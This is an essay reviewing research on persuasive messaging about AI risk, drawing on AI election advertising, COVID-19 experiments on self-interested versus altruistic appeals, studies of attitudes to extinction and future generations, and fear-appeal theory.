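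On the pro-industry side, a group called Build American AI paid influencers to promote AI. WIRED (2026) describes a post in which a family influencer explained how AI helps her stay organised, which appeals to self-interest by offering a benefit. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* describes the campaign's second phase, in which marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans.

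Candidates themselves talked more about household bills. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found messages about holding the industry to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. Democrats used them in 125 races and Republicans in 28. The most common themes were the cost of living, often blamed on data centres, and corruption in Washington. Some advertisements covered children's safety, AI-assisted denials of health coverage, and the dangers of AI.

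This count doesn't measure how often candidates mentioned jobs or extinction, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online". They could have missed an advertisement that only said "AI will take your job". Tech Oversight also argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these messages without strong test results. Campaigns do test messages, but they also copy each other, and private tests are weak evidence when nobody else can examine them.

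Another Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for voting to block state AI laws. Curi (2026) reports in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that polls the group commissioned in their districts had found voters more concerned about efforts to block these laws than about data centres. The group's message is a collective one about lost protection, and it appeals to concern about who makes the rules. The polls did not measure the effect of the advertisements.

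The election results can't fill that gap. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that a bad year for Republicans mattered more than what the advertisements said about AI. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

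No randomised test of these advertisements' effects appears to be public. A committee could run one by randomly assigning neighbourhoods in a district to see its advertisements about jobs, its advertisements about children or catastrophe, or neither. It could then survey residents of all three groups about their views on AI rules and their vote.

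## "Protect yourself" against "protect others": experiments from COVID-19

Experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic come much closer to a fair test of self-interested and altruistic messages than the AI message tests do. Handwashing, distancing and vaccination can protect both the people who do them and others. Researchers could therefore keep the threat and the requested action the same and change only whom they told people the action would protect.

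### "A serious threat to you"

Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021), in *Don’t get it or don’t spread it*, compared these appeals online with 2,176 Americans on 14 and 16 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases. Participants read general information about the virus, then a short passage and a flier that came in three versions. The personal version urged readers to avoid catching the virus and getting very ill or dying. The public version urged them to avoid spreading it and causing people in their community to get very ill or die. The third version combined the two. On the first day, a control group read nothing.

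Participants then rated from 0 to 100, on sliders, how firmly they intended to take 11 precautions, such as washing their hands more often and staying at home. The team repeated the comparison between 17 and 30 April, when the country had at least 500,000 confirmed cases. This time it used updated texts and another 3,985 people, who answered both before and after reading.

| Version | Description of the virus | Average intention in March | Rise after reading in April |
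|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | "a serious threat to you" | 79.9 | 3.6 |
| Public | "a serious threat to your community" | 82.5 | 3.3 |
| Both | "a serious threat to you and your community" | 81.1 | 3.0 |

In March, the public version beat the personal one by 2.6 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. By late April this advantage had gone, and after adjusting for people's earlier answers, the public version was 0.1 points behind (95% confidence interval roughly −0.7 to +0.4). An advantage as large as the one in March would almost certainly have shown up. There was no control group to show whether asking people twice inflated the April rises, but any inflation should have been about equal across all three.

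Jordan and colleagues don't know why the advantage disappeared. By April, people may have found it easier to believe that the virus could hurt them, which would have helped the personal version. But the April study asked about different precautions, including letting the government track one's health data, so the date may not be the reason. The March result also depended on the question. When the team asked on 14 March about avoiding particular places, such as bars and gyms, the three versions did about equally well.

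A later test measured behaviour. From 21 to 23 December 2020, a COVID-19 newsletter with 152,556 subscribers encouraged readers to install a contact-tracing app, which tells users if they have been near an infected person. Of those who opened the email, 6.3% clicked the link when the text said the app would help them get treatment sooner, 6.6% when it said the app would stop them spreading the virus, and 7.3% when it said both. These gaps are small enough that something other than the message could explain them, because the newsletter divided subscribers by surname and sent each group its text on a different day, with different news underneath.

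The surveys also contain indirect evidence that people take precautions partly for others' sake. People's intentions to take precautions were more closely related to how threatening they thought the virus was to society than to how threatening they thought it was to themselves. Some participants had also played games for real money between 2012 and 2018, and those who had given more to strangers had slightly firmer intentions in 2020. But a message may not be able to increase concern for others, since none of the three versions changed how threatening people found the virus to themselves or to their community.

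### Signs above hospital soap dispensers

The most striking result in favour of altruistic messages is older than COVID-19. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. One read, "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients", and a control sign read, "Gel in, wash out." Over two weeks, staff used 54% of the contents of the dispensers with the patient sign, compared with 37% before the signs went up. Use barely changed under the personal sign (35% to 34%) or the control sign (38% to 40%).

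Nine months later, trained observers secretly watched staff on eight other units of the hospital, four with each of the two main signs. On the units with the patient sign, staff cleaned their hands on 81% of the occasions when they should have before the sign went up, and on 89% afterwards. On the units with the personal sign, the figure stayed at 80%.

These experiments measured what people did, which few of the COVID-19 studies did. But the gap between the two signs in the dispenser experiment was about one standard deviation, more than six times the gap that Jordan and colleagues found in March. With only 22 or 23 dispensers per sign, luck probably accounts for part of it. The second experiment has a similar weakness, because it covered only eight units, and staff on the same unit share habits and managers. Grant and Hofmann report that the pattern held when they allowed for differences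 between units.

Patients are also a special kind of "others", since caring for them is the staff's job. The patient sign is more like a message to teachers that AI could harm their pupils than one to citizens that AI could harm humanity.

### Why vaccine studies favoured personal benefit

Several vaccine studies had the opposite result. *Effects of different types of written vaccination information on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Freeman, Loe and colleagues, 2021) tested ten short texts in January and February 2021, with each of 18,855 British adults given one. All the texts included a statement that the vaccines were safe and effective, and nine added something more. None of the additions made a clear difference to people who were willing to have the vaccine or merely doubtful.

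The additions did matter for the strongly hesitant, who planned to put off the vaccine for as long as possible or never have it. On a scale from 7 to 35, where higher scores mean more hesitancy, the text about personal benefit lowered their average by 1.5 points compared with the basic statement. The text about not infecting others lowered it by 0.5, which could easily be chance. Adding the collective benefits to the personal one made the text less effective, lowering the average by only 0.4. Even the most effective text left the group's average at 27, so most of these people were still very hesitant.

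Ashworth, Thunström and colleagues (2021), in *Emphasize personal health benefits to boost COVID-19 vaccination rates*, found a similar ranking among 3,048 Americans around the turn of 2021. Without extra information, 49% said they would take a vaccine. This rose to 58% among those who read about protecting family, friends and community, and to 65% among those who read about protecting their own health. With about 340 people in each of those two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 points. The personal message probably did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

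A much larger trial in Israel measured vaccinations, but it didn't directly compare appeals to self-interest with appeals to protect others. *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination through behaviorally informed reminders* (Berliner Senderey, Ohana and colleagues, 2022) analysed text messages sent to about 768,000 unvaccinated people. Over eight days, 23.8% of those who read that the vaccine cut COVID-19 illness by 94% got vaccinated, compared with 21.7% of those invited to join 3.5 million citizens who had protected "themselves and those they care about". The first message didn't specify who would benefit, and the second mentioned both the reader and people close to them, so the trial is better evidence for stating a benefit than for making it personal.

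### How large the difference is overall

The two kinds of message have almost the same effect when researchers pool the trials. *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk* (Grimani, Antonopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 randomised trials from 11 countries, nearly all about COVID-19, and combined results from 21 of them. Messages about protecting the public raised people's intentions to take precautions by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for messages about protecting loved ones and 0.08 for messages about protecting oneself.

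Grimani and colleagues still suggest that altruistic messages may work better, partly because only these had clear effects on some individual precautions, such as wearing masks. That is weak support, because the pooled effects of the two kinds of message are nearly identical, and there was too little data on social distancing to estimate the effect of self-interested messages. The team reports low confidence in the pooled figures. The search for studies also ended in March 2022, and the pooled estimate includes no trials that measured behaviour, because none were reported in enough detail.

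*Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (Çat, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment using Facebook adverts that reached 14.9 million people in six countries between October 2021 and January 2022. The adverts linked to government vaccination pages. Some had the words "Protect your life", "Protect lives in your family" or "Protect lives in your community", while a placebo advert had the same picture and link but no such appeal.

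In the United States, the family advert got about as many clicks as the placebo, while the adverts about the reader's own life and about the community got fewer. The family advert got more clicks than the placebo in Taiwan and Turkey, but none of the three made a clear difference in Brazil. Few people clicked on any of the adverts, at most 192 in every 100,000 reached. Meta, which owns Facebook, doesn't disclose exactly how it decides who sees which advert, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

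Jordan and colleagues describe an earlier Facebook experiment in which "protect your community" drew fewer clicks than "protect yourself", while "protect your loved ones" drew as many. Appealing to family therefore seems fairly safe, though we can infer little about concern for strangers from its success.

Combining the two appeals, as many AI scripts do, has no reliable advantage either. The combination did best in the newsletter, made no clear difference in Jordan and colleagues' surveys, and did worse than an appeal to personal benefit alone among the strongly hesitant participants in Freeman and colleagues' study.

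### Three explanations for the mixed results

Altruistic messages may succeed because people underrate their own risk. Hospital staff meet germs all day and rarely get ill, so a warning about their own health contradicts their experience. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Patients’ Health Motivates Workers To Wash Their Hands*, Grant imagines their reasoning: "If I don't wash my hands, I'll be okay." Staff have no such reason to think patients are safe. Grant and Hofmann didn't measure whether staff felt invulnerable, but other research is consistent with this explanation. *Framing vaccination as a collective responsibility increases intentions to vaccinate* (2026) notes that earlier studies found personal appeals for vaccination more effective among people who thought they were at high risk of illness.

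This could matter a great deal for AI, because most workers aren't worried about losing their own jobs to it. A message about other people's jobs doesn't have to convince them that their own are at risk.

Duties to others may also feel more binding than advice about one's own health. People can choose to accept a risk to themselves, but passing a disease to someone else is harder to justify. In *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior*, Ceylan and Hayran (2021) proposed that altruistic messages work on people with little fear of the virus by giving them a sense of joint responsibility. The hospital results for different staff only weakly support an explanation based on duty. Doctors cleaned their hands much more often after the patient sign went up (from 72% to 93% of occasions), but they also improved under the personal sign (from 73% to 88%). Each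 figure comes from fewer than 30 observations.

Distrust might explain why messages about personal benefit worked better on people who resisted vaccines. People who distrust the government may reject its view of what they owe society but still want to avoid getting ill. Among Ashworth and colleagues' participants who didn't want the vaccine, 75% doubted that its developers and the American drug regulator would be truthful about its benefits and risks. The personal message also had a larger effect on conservatives than on moderates or liberals. But people who distrust the government should also doubt its claims about their own health. Neither Ashworth's team nor Freeman's varied who the message came from.

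Freeman and colleagues have a simpler explanation. People who think a vaccine is dangerous are already weighing a risk to their own bodies, so they naturally weigh it against a benefit of the same kind. If this is right, the vaccine results probably don't apply well to AI, because signing a petition for AI rules involves no comparable risk. They might apply to people who rely on AI at work and expect regulation to make it less useful or more expensive.

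All these explanations assume that readers think mainly of the person the message names, but many probably don't. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* (Bokemper, Huber and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in North America and Europe in which more than 80% of people said they kept their distance to protect both themselves and others. Such people may think of both, regardless of which version they read, which could help explain why the average differences are so small.

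### From washing hands to supporting a law

Handwashing protects a person whether or not anyone else does it, but supporting a law on AI protects her only if enough other people support it, the law passes, and it works. Someone who cares only about her own job can let others campaign and still benefit if they succeed. As the petition arithmetic showed, a signer can value the benefit her signature brings to others far more than her own share of it.

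This difference should make altruistic messages more effective, relative to self-interested ones, than they were in the COVID-19 studies. The effect should be strongest for actions that take time or money, such as calling a representative, and weaker when a survey asks whether people support a law. Saying yes takes no time or money, and a worker who would gain from the law has a selfish reason to favour it even if her answer changes nothing. Researchers could therefore find no difference between the messages in opinions about a law, even if the altruistic one gets more petition signatures.

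The public version in March warned readers that they could cause other people's deaths, but few readers of a message about AI will cause a stranger to lose her job, apart from managers who decide whether to replace staff. Most people feel a stronger duty not to harm others than to protect them from harm by someone else, so an altruistic message about AI is probably less persuasive than one about COVID-19.

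Nobody has measured how large these two effects are for AI. The COVID-19 evidence gives no good reason to assume that a self-interested message is the safer choice, especially for a campaign meant to get people to act. It also suggests that the difference will be small if the messages are otherwise the same.

### An AI experiment with the same design

An AI experiment could test the argument about laws directly by using a harm that people can fight both privately and politically, such as phone scams with AI-copied voices. Suppose a free app blocks scam calls and shares the numbers so that it can block them for other users too. Researchers could ask some people to install the app and others to sign a petition for a law that makes phone companies block the calls.

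| | Install the app | Sign the petition |
|---|---|---|
| **Self** | "Scammers can use AI to copy a voice and steal your savings. This app helps block their calls to you." | "Scammers can use AI to copy a voice and steal your savings. This law would help block their calls to you." |
| **Others** | "Scammers can use AI to copy a voice and steal strangers' savings. This app helps block their calls to strangers." | "Scammers can use AI to copy a voice and steal strangers' savings. This law would help block their calls to strangers." |

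Two control groups would read an equally long text on another subject before getting one of the two requests. The main outcomes would be whether people install the app or sign the petition. If the argument about laws is right, the self-interested text should compare more favorably with the altruistic one for the app than for the petition. If the gap between the texts is the same for both requests, the COVID-19 results probably carry over to AI laws more directly than the argument implies.

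Detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, the size in Grimani and colleagues' review, takes about 2,450 people per group, or 14,700 across all six groups. With that many people, the experiment could detect an average gap of about 0.06 standard deviations between the self-interested and altruistic texts. It could detect a difference in that gap between the app and the petition only if the difference were at least about 0.11 standard deviations.

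Before sending the texts, researchers should ask people how likely they think they are to fall for such a scam and how much they trust the government. The answers would show whether the altruistic text works better on people who feel safe, and whether the self-interested text works better on people who distrust authority. After people read the texts, researchers should ask each group how likely, imminent and serious they think the harm is, because "strangers" might make readers imagine a different kind of scam. Randomly naming either a government agency or a consumer group as the sender would test distrust more directly.

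A version about jobs could offer everyone both a petition and a link to a training course, to see whether people who read the self-interested text choose the course instead of the petition. Researchers should also repeat the experiment after a few months, since the advantage Jordan and colleagues found for altruistic messages in March 2020 had disappeared by the end of April.

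## Appeals to future generations: experiments on climate and extinction

Unlike COVID-19 messages, which were about protecting people alive at the time, warnings about extinction are sometimes about protecting future generations, who will never exist if humanity dies out. These appeals rely on listeners seeing the loss of those generations as a large part of what makes extinction bad, but most people don't see it that way unless someone draws their attention to it.

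### How bad people think extinction would be

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) put a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to 1,251 British adults. The control group compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank these outcomes the same way, so the useful question is whether going from 80% dead to 100% dead is worse than going from no deaths to 80%.

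In a world of 8 billion people, the catastrophe that kills 80% costs 6.4 billion lives, and killing everyone costs another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only these deaths will think that the last 20% matter much less than the 80%. But survivors could rebuild, so only extinction also costs every later generation. Let F be the number of future people, and w the weight that someone gives to each of them compared with a person alive today. For her, going from 80% to 100% is worse if

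1.6 billion + w × F > 6.4 billion

which means that w × F must be more than 4.8 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of F is at least 10¹⁶. With that figure, w needs to be only about one two-millionth.

Schubert and colleagues count people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they think going from 80% of humanity dying to 100% is worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dying. The table gives the share who thought so, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

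| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A promise that the long future would be extremely good | 77% | 67% | 77% |

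The team used the zebra and infertility versions to make people think less about the victims' suffering. Both raised the share of British readers who found extinction uniquely bad, though the rise for infertility in the American sample was not quite statistically significant. The reminder is more useful for anyone writing about AI. It roughly doubled the share in both countries, so many people seem to leave out future generations because they aren't thinking about them, rather than because they have decided those generations don't matter. Even with the reminder, half of the British readers and most of the American ones did not find extinction uniquely bad.

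The promise of a wonderful future worked best, but campaigners cannot honestly make it. The same team separately surveyed 183 Americans, who generally expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected it to be better thought extinction was worse. An appeal to future generations may therefore have little effect on people who expect those generations to live miserable lives.

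People may also value humanity's survival for reasons other than the happiness of future people. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. A message about the end of everything humanity has built might therefore work better than one about the number of people who would never be born.

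### Where preventing extinction ranks

People can think extinction would be terrible and still want the government to deal with healthcare first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Surveys that ask only about extinction probably overstate how salient it is to people.

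The median American in this research put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to deserve top priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%. Someone who accepted Bostrom's numbers would set a far lower threshold.

Coleman and colleagues tried twice to raise the priority that people give to extinction. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. Thinking about the city made the much larger stakes of extinction easier to see, and this group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But when ranking extinction against issues such as healthcare, this group did not give it clearly higher priority than the other half did.

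In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the likelihood of an event by its consequences. The lesson didn't change their priorities either, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those who hadn't taken it. This suggests that careful reasoning about probability can make people less worried.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. However, on a scale from −3 (favour the other issue) to +3 (favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged +0.5 in the city experiment and −0.7 in the one with the lesson. Differences in the questionnaires or samples therefore shifted the answers by more than a point, though neither treatment did. The team finished collecting data in March 2024 and asked about extinction from any cause, so preventing extinction from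 AI may rank higher now.

### Letters from a child in 2050

Climate researchers have tested whether appeals to future generations change support for policies. In one experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read one of three texts about life in 2050: a factual climate report, a letter from a stranger in the future, or a letter from their own child in the future. GPT-4 wrote the letters. For the child's letter, parents supplied the child's name, age, gender and location and chose a picture to represent the child.

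Each text described two futures, one in which society acted on climate change and one in which it did little. Parents then rated their support for a package of climate policies from 1 to 7 and decided whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The main analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who opened both descriptions.

| Effect compared with the factual report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
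|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Support for the policies (1–7) | −0.01 (95% CI −0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Share who donated | +3 points (−2 to 9) | +4 points (−2 to 10) |

Both letters made parents feel more for people in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on policy support or donations. A letter from the parent's own child did not affect either outcome more than a stranger's letter did. The published figures imply that the child's letter raised policy support by at most about 0.2 points more than the stranger's, and it may have done slightly worse.

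This result is limited evidence against the common advice to talk about the listener's own children. Every participant was a parent, and many probably thought of their own child while reading the stranger's letter. Some may have found it odd or manipulative for a computer to write in their child's name, but the team didn't measure trust or discomfort. A letter from a real child might be more effective. Powdthavee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which parents invested more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was.

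The comparison is also weaker because it includes only parents who opened both futures. If the 2,422 eligible parents were split evenly, about 82% of those with the report opened both, compared with 64% of those with the stranger's letter and 59% of those with the child's. The parents who kept reading the letters may have cared more about climate change than those who stopped. That should have made the letters look more effective than they were, so it probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

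### Why more empathy didn't mean more support

Parents who scored one point higher on empathy scored about half a point higher on support for the policies. If empathy caused that support, the stranger's letter should have raised support by 0.63 × 0.52, or about 0.33 points. It didn't, so either something else in the letters lowered support by about as much, or empathy doesn't cause support, and people who already like climate policies feel more for future generations.

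There is some evidence for the first possibility. The letters made parents feel better about the good future and worse about the bad one, but they also made the good one seem less likely, by 0.42 points out of 7 for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Parents who thought it less likely also supported the policies less, by about a quarter of a point for each point of likelihood. For the stranger's letter, this would lower support by about 0.1 points, or roughly a third of the gap. The team hadn't planned this analysis, and a correlation between two answers can't show that one causes the other. Still, campaigners who describe a future in which people have made AI safe should check whether the description makes that future seem less likely.

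### Letters to an adult in 2055

Writing a letter to people in the future has worked better than reading a letter presented as coming from the future. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 treatments among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

In one treatment, participants thought of a child under five and imagined the child as an adult in about 2055, with a family. They then wrote to this person about what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave a healthy planet. The instructions also asked them to say how they wanted future generations to remember them. The results differed across the four outcomes:

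- **Support for climate policies** rose by 2.6 points out of 100, more than with any other treatment. The letter worked on almost everyone except the strongest sceptics.
- **Belief in climate change** rose by no more than 2.3 points, the gain from the best treatment, which made the effects of climate change feel closer.
- **Willingness to share a climate fact on social media** generally rose under all the treatments, with the largest gain, 12.1 points, coming from a frightening message.
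- **Tree planting** fell. Participants could have up to eight real trees planted by searching pages of numbers for particular combinations, and letter-writers completed fewer pages than the control group.

The fall in tree planting could be due to tiredness. The treatments that reduced it were also the longest, and people who have just written a letter may not want to search through numbers. When the team adjusted for time, five treatments seemed to increase tree planting, but the letter wasn't one of them. Writing a letter about AI may therefore not lead people to volunteer or call a politician.

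### Why writing might work where reading did not

The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. A gain of 2.6 points out of 100 is equivalent to 0.16 points on Powdthavee's scale from 1 to 7. The confidence interval for the stranger's letter includes an effect of that size, while the one for the child's letter just excludes it. The control groups also read different texts. If Powdthavee's factual report raised support for climate policies, a letter that raised it equally would appear to have no effect. The Dickens text used as the control in the other experiment is unlikely to have changed views on carbon taxes.

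Still, Vlasceanu and colleagues found much stronger effects on policy support in the United States and similar countries than worldwide. If this was true of the letter, American parents who wrote one probably gained more than 0.16 points, and there is a real difference to explain.

People who write a letter must think of their own reasons to care, which they may find more convincing than a stranger's. They also describe themselves as people who protect the planet, and may want their later answers to match. That consistency could reflect a lasting commitment or the same pressure that inflates results in before-and-after surveys. Asking about policy support a month later would help distinguish the two.

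The instructions also left out the bleak future that the parents in Powdthavee's study read about. Writers described what they could do, which may have made success seem more likely. Bosetti (2022) reports a similar effect in an online experiment with 1,378 people, in which participants decided whether to contribute to something that would benefit later participants. Asking them to predict how generous later generations would be, without having them read anything frightening about the future, raised the contribution rate from 46% to over 60%.

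No experiment seems to have directly compared writing a letter with reading the same letter. A simple experiment on AI risk would ask some people to write to a child about what they will do to make AI safe, and have others read one of those letters. If writing works better, it would suit campaign meetings and classrooms but would be hard to use in a 30-second video.

### The wish to leave a good legacy

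The letter in the 63-country experiment combined concern for future people with concern for how they will remember the writer. The second concern is partly selfish, even though other people are the ones at risk. Researchers distinguish the wish to have a lasting effect from the wish for a good reputation, as *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* explains.

In the best-known experiment, *How will I be remembered?* (2015), Zaval and colleagues raised people's donations to an environmental charity, intentions to protect the environment, and belief in climate change by getting them to think about their legacy. The exercise asks people to write about the legacy they want to leave and the skills and traits they would like to pass on, and it need not mention the environment. Later researchers have reused it.

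*Responsibility to future generations*, a later experiment with more than 3,000 people, included both this exercise and a letter to someone born in 2022 who would be 28 in 2050. According to ICPSR's *Protect future generations, a more effective approach to environmental messaging*, the letter raised support for environmental policies and charities the most. Unlike a general reflection on legacy, a letter about climate change gives people a particular problem to act on.

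Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier research and found that legacy prompts can increase several environmental outcomes, but that experiments on responsibility to future generations were less conclusive. Some groups may also respond more than others. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) reports a study in which thinking about future generations made women, but not men, more willing to make sacrifices for them.

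Some researchers explain the legacy motive through terror management theory, which has done poorly in large replications. The effect of legacy prompts may not depend on that theory being correct, because people can want their grandchildren to think well of them without being reminded of death.

*The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action* reports that older people care more about their legacy, so appeals to legacy may be most useful with them in messages about AI. Most of them have no job to lose to AI, and a message about the world they leave behind would give them a different reason to act. But nobody appears to have tested a legacy message about AI, and warning of extinction could weaken its appeal, since people who believe that humanity will end soon may not expect anyone to be left to remember them.

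### What tests of longtermism show

The main evidence on AI comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members who work on AI hold some version of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Rethink Priorities, a research group connected to the movement, tested how much the public likes this idea in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (2024).

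About 1,200 British adults rated several ideas from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). AI safety averaged 6.00, reducing global catastrophic risks 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. A randomly chosen respondent had about a 78% chance of rating AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism also came last among about 2,100 American adults, whether they saw the term, a description or both.

The American study's description of longtermism referred to a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Its description of reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future) listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies. People may have preferred the second description because it was concrete, or because they could agree with it by opposing disasters, without accepting a philosophy. Neither description specified who AI would harm, and the study did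 not measure support for regulation. The scores are therefore a good reason to avoid the word "longtermism" in a leaflet, but only weak evidence against mentioning future generations.

Earlier message tests by Rethink Priorities support keeping future generations in the message. One of the three best messages was about the odds that "your children or grandchildren" would face a disaster, and another was about a good future for "our children's children" and their children. People seem comfortable with appeals to future generations when those are two or three generations after their own.

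### "You and everyone you know"

The writer Scott Alexander thinks most warnings about AI don't need to mention future generations. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), he wrote that if AI could kill everyone within a few decades, it could kill "you and everyone you know". A campaigner who begins with people in the year 30,000 has to win an argument about moral philosophy before mentioning the danger. Listeners may also accuse her of neglecting people who are suffering now. If she begins with the threat to her listeners' lives, she and they can argue about whether the danger is real, which is the more important question.

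Alexander also thinks that caring about the distant future rarely changes what people should do. In one of his examples, someone can either save a billion people from poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice is worth 100 million lives. Only someone who counts future generations has a reason to prefer preventing the war, but Alexander doubts that real choices are ever that evenly balanced. The lives of people alive today are reason enough to act, given the usual estimates of the danger from AI.

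His case has become stronger as warnings of extinction within a decade have become common. But he did not test his assumption that the threat of death is persuasive. When Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction messages with messages about jobs and children, the extinction messages ranked last. Beginning with the listener's death may therefore avoid the philosophy without persuading many people.

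William MacAskill, a philosopher who popularised longtermism, replied that it wasn't obvious which pitch the public prefers and that it probably depended on the audience. He also objected that campaigners should promote their goals, not just whatever argument currently leads to the right action. For instance, people who give up meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help a campaigner who wants to protect animals.

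A listener who cares only about herself might want faster AI progress. Suppose a 70-year-old expects to live another 15 years. She thinks that rapid AI development has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon and a 30% chance of producing medicines that would give her 20 extra years. On average, she would lose 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 years and gain 0.3 × 20 = 6 years. If development slowed, the medicines might come too late for her, but her grandchildren could still get them, with less risk of dying first. If she cares enough about her grandchildren, she will want AI companies to slow down.

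MacAskill had Silicon Valley in mind, where this kind of optimism is common. The problem is probably smaller with the general public, since participants in Engagious' dial tests doubted promises of longer lives. He also worried that people who joined because they feared for their own lives would leave if progress slowed, and that they would ignore dangers that kill nobody, such as AI locking in bad values for centuries.

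Some organisations have moved towards Alexander's position anyway. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the funder Open Philanthropy replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risk" in the name of one of its teams. The post attributes such changes almost entirely to worries about public relations. It acknowledges that they may attract more money, but warns that they could harm both honest discussion within the movement and work on the long-term future unrelated to catastrophes.

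Future generations may still be worth mentioning to audiences who already worry about them, such as the "World Guardians" in the Seismic research. A psychology professor who commented on Alexander's post agreed that the threat of death gets more attention from most people, but suspected that a hopeful picture of the future would do more for those who are already alarmed and close to giving up. He added that death may be less frightening to religious people who expect an afterlife. He thought they might respond better to a message about future generations, provided that the future sounded familiar enough to be worth saving and not like a world of machines.

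## Fear, hope and fatalism: an Oxford experiment and the research on fear appeals

Someone who believes a warning that AI could kill everyone may call her representative, or she may decide that nothing can be done and avoid the subject. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly using messages about smoking, cancer and infections. Much of their work suggests that people's reactions depend on efficacy, the belief that a proposed remedy would work and that they can help bring it about.

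### How fear leads to action or denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte calls her theory the extended parallel process model. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes two judgements that people make when they hear a frightening message, and what follows from them:

1. The listener judges the threat. She asks how bad it is and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she ignores the message.
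2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy. She asks whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems high, she tries to control the danger. Someone who is afraid of skin cancer buys sunscreen.
4. If efficacy seems low, she tries to control her fear instead. She may deny the danger, avoid thinking about it, or get angry at a message that she feels is manipulating her.

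The threat therefore determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their fear.

An easy remedy doesn't help if people don't feel threatened. In 1988, American officials urged about 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because most didn't think they were at risk. Workers who think their jobs are safe from AI may ignore warnings about job loss for the same reason.

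Witte also describes a critical point, at which the threat starts to seem bigger than anything the listener could do about it. Suppose someone rates threat and efficacy from 0 to 10, and her efficacy is 5. Raising the threat from 2 to 4 makes her keener to act, but raising it to 6 makes her start managing her fear instead. Someone with an efficacy of 9 would still be getting keener to act at 6, so a frightening sentence that motivates one listener could paralyse another.

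This theory improves on an earlier one by the psychologist Leventhal, which introduced the distinction between controlling danger and controlling fear. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, complained that nobody could test the earlier theory, because it allowed for every possible result without specifying when each would occur. Witte supplied the missing condition, efficacy. But the critical point is still hard to test, because threat and efficacy have no common scale, and a researcher whose message fails can always say afterwards that the threat must have been too big.

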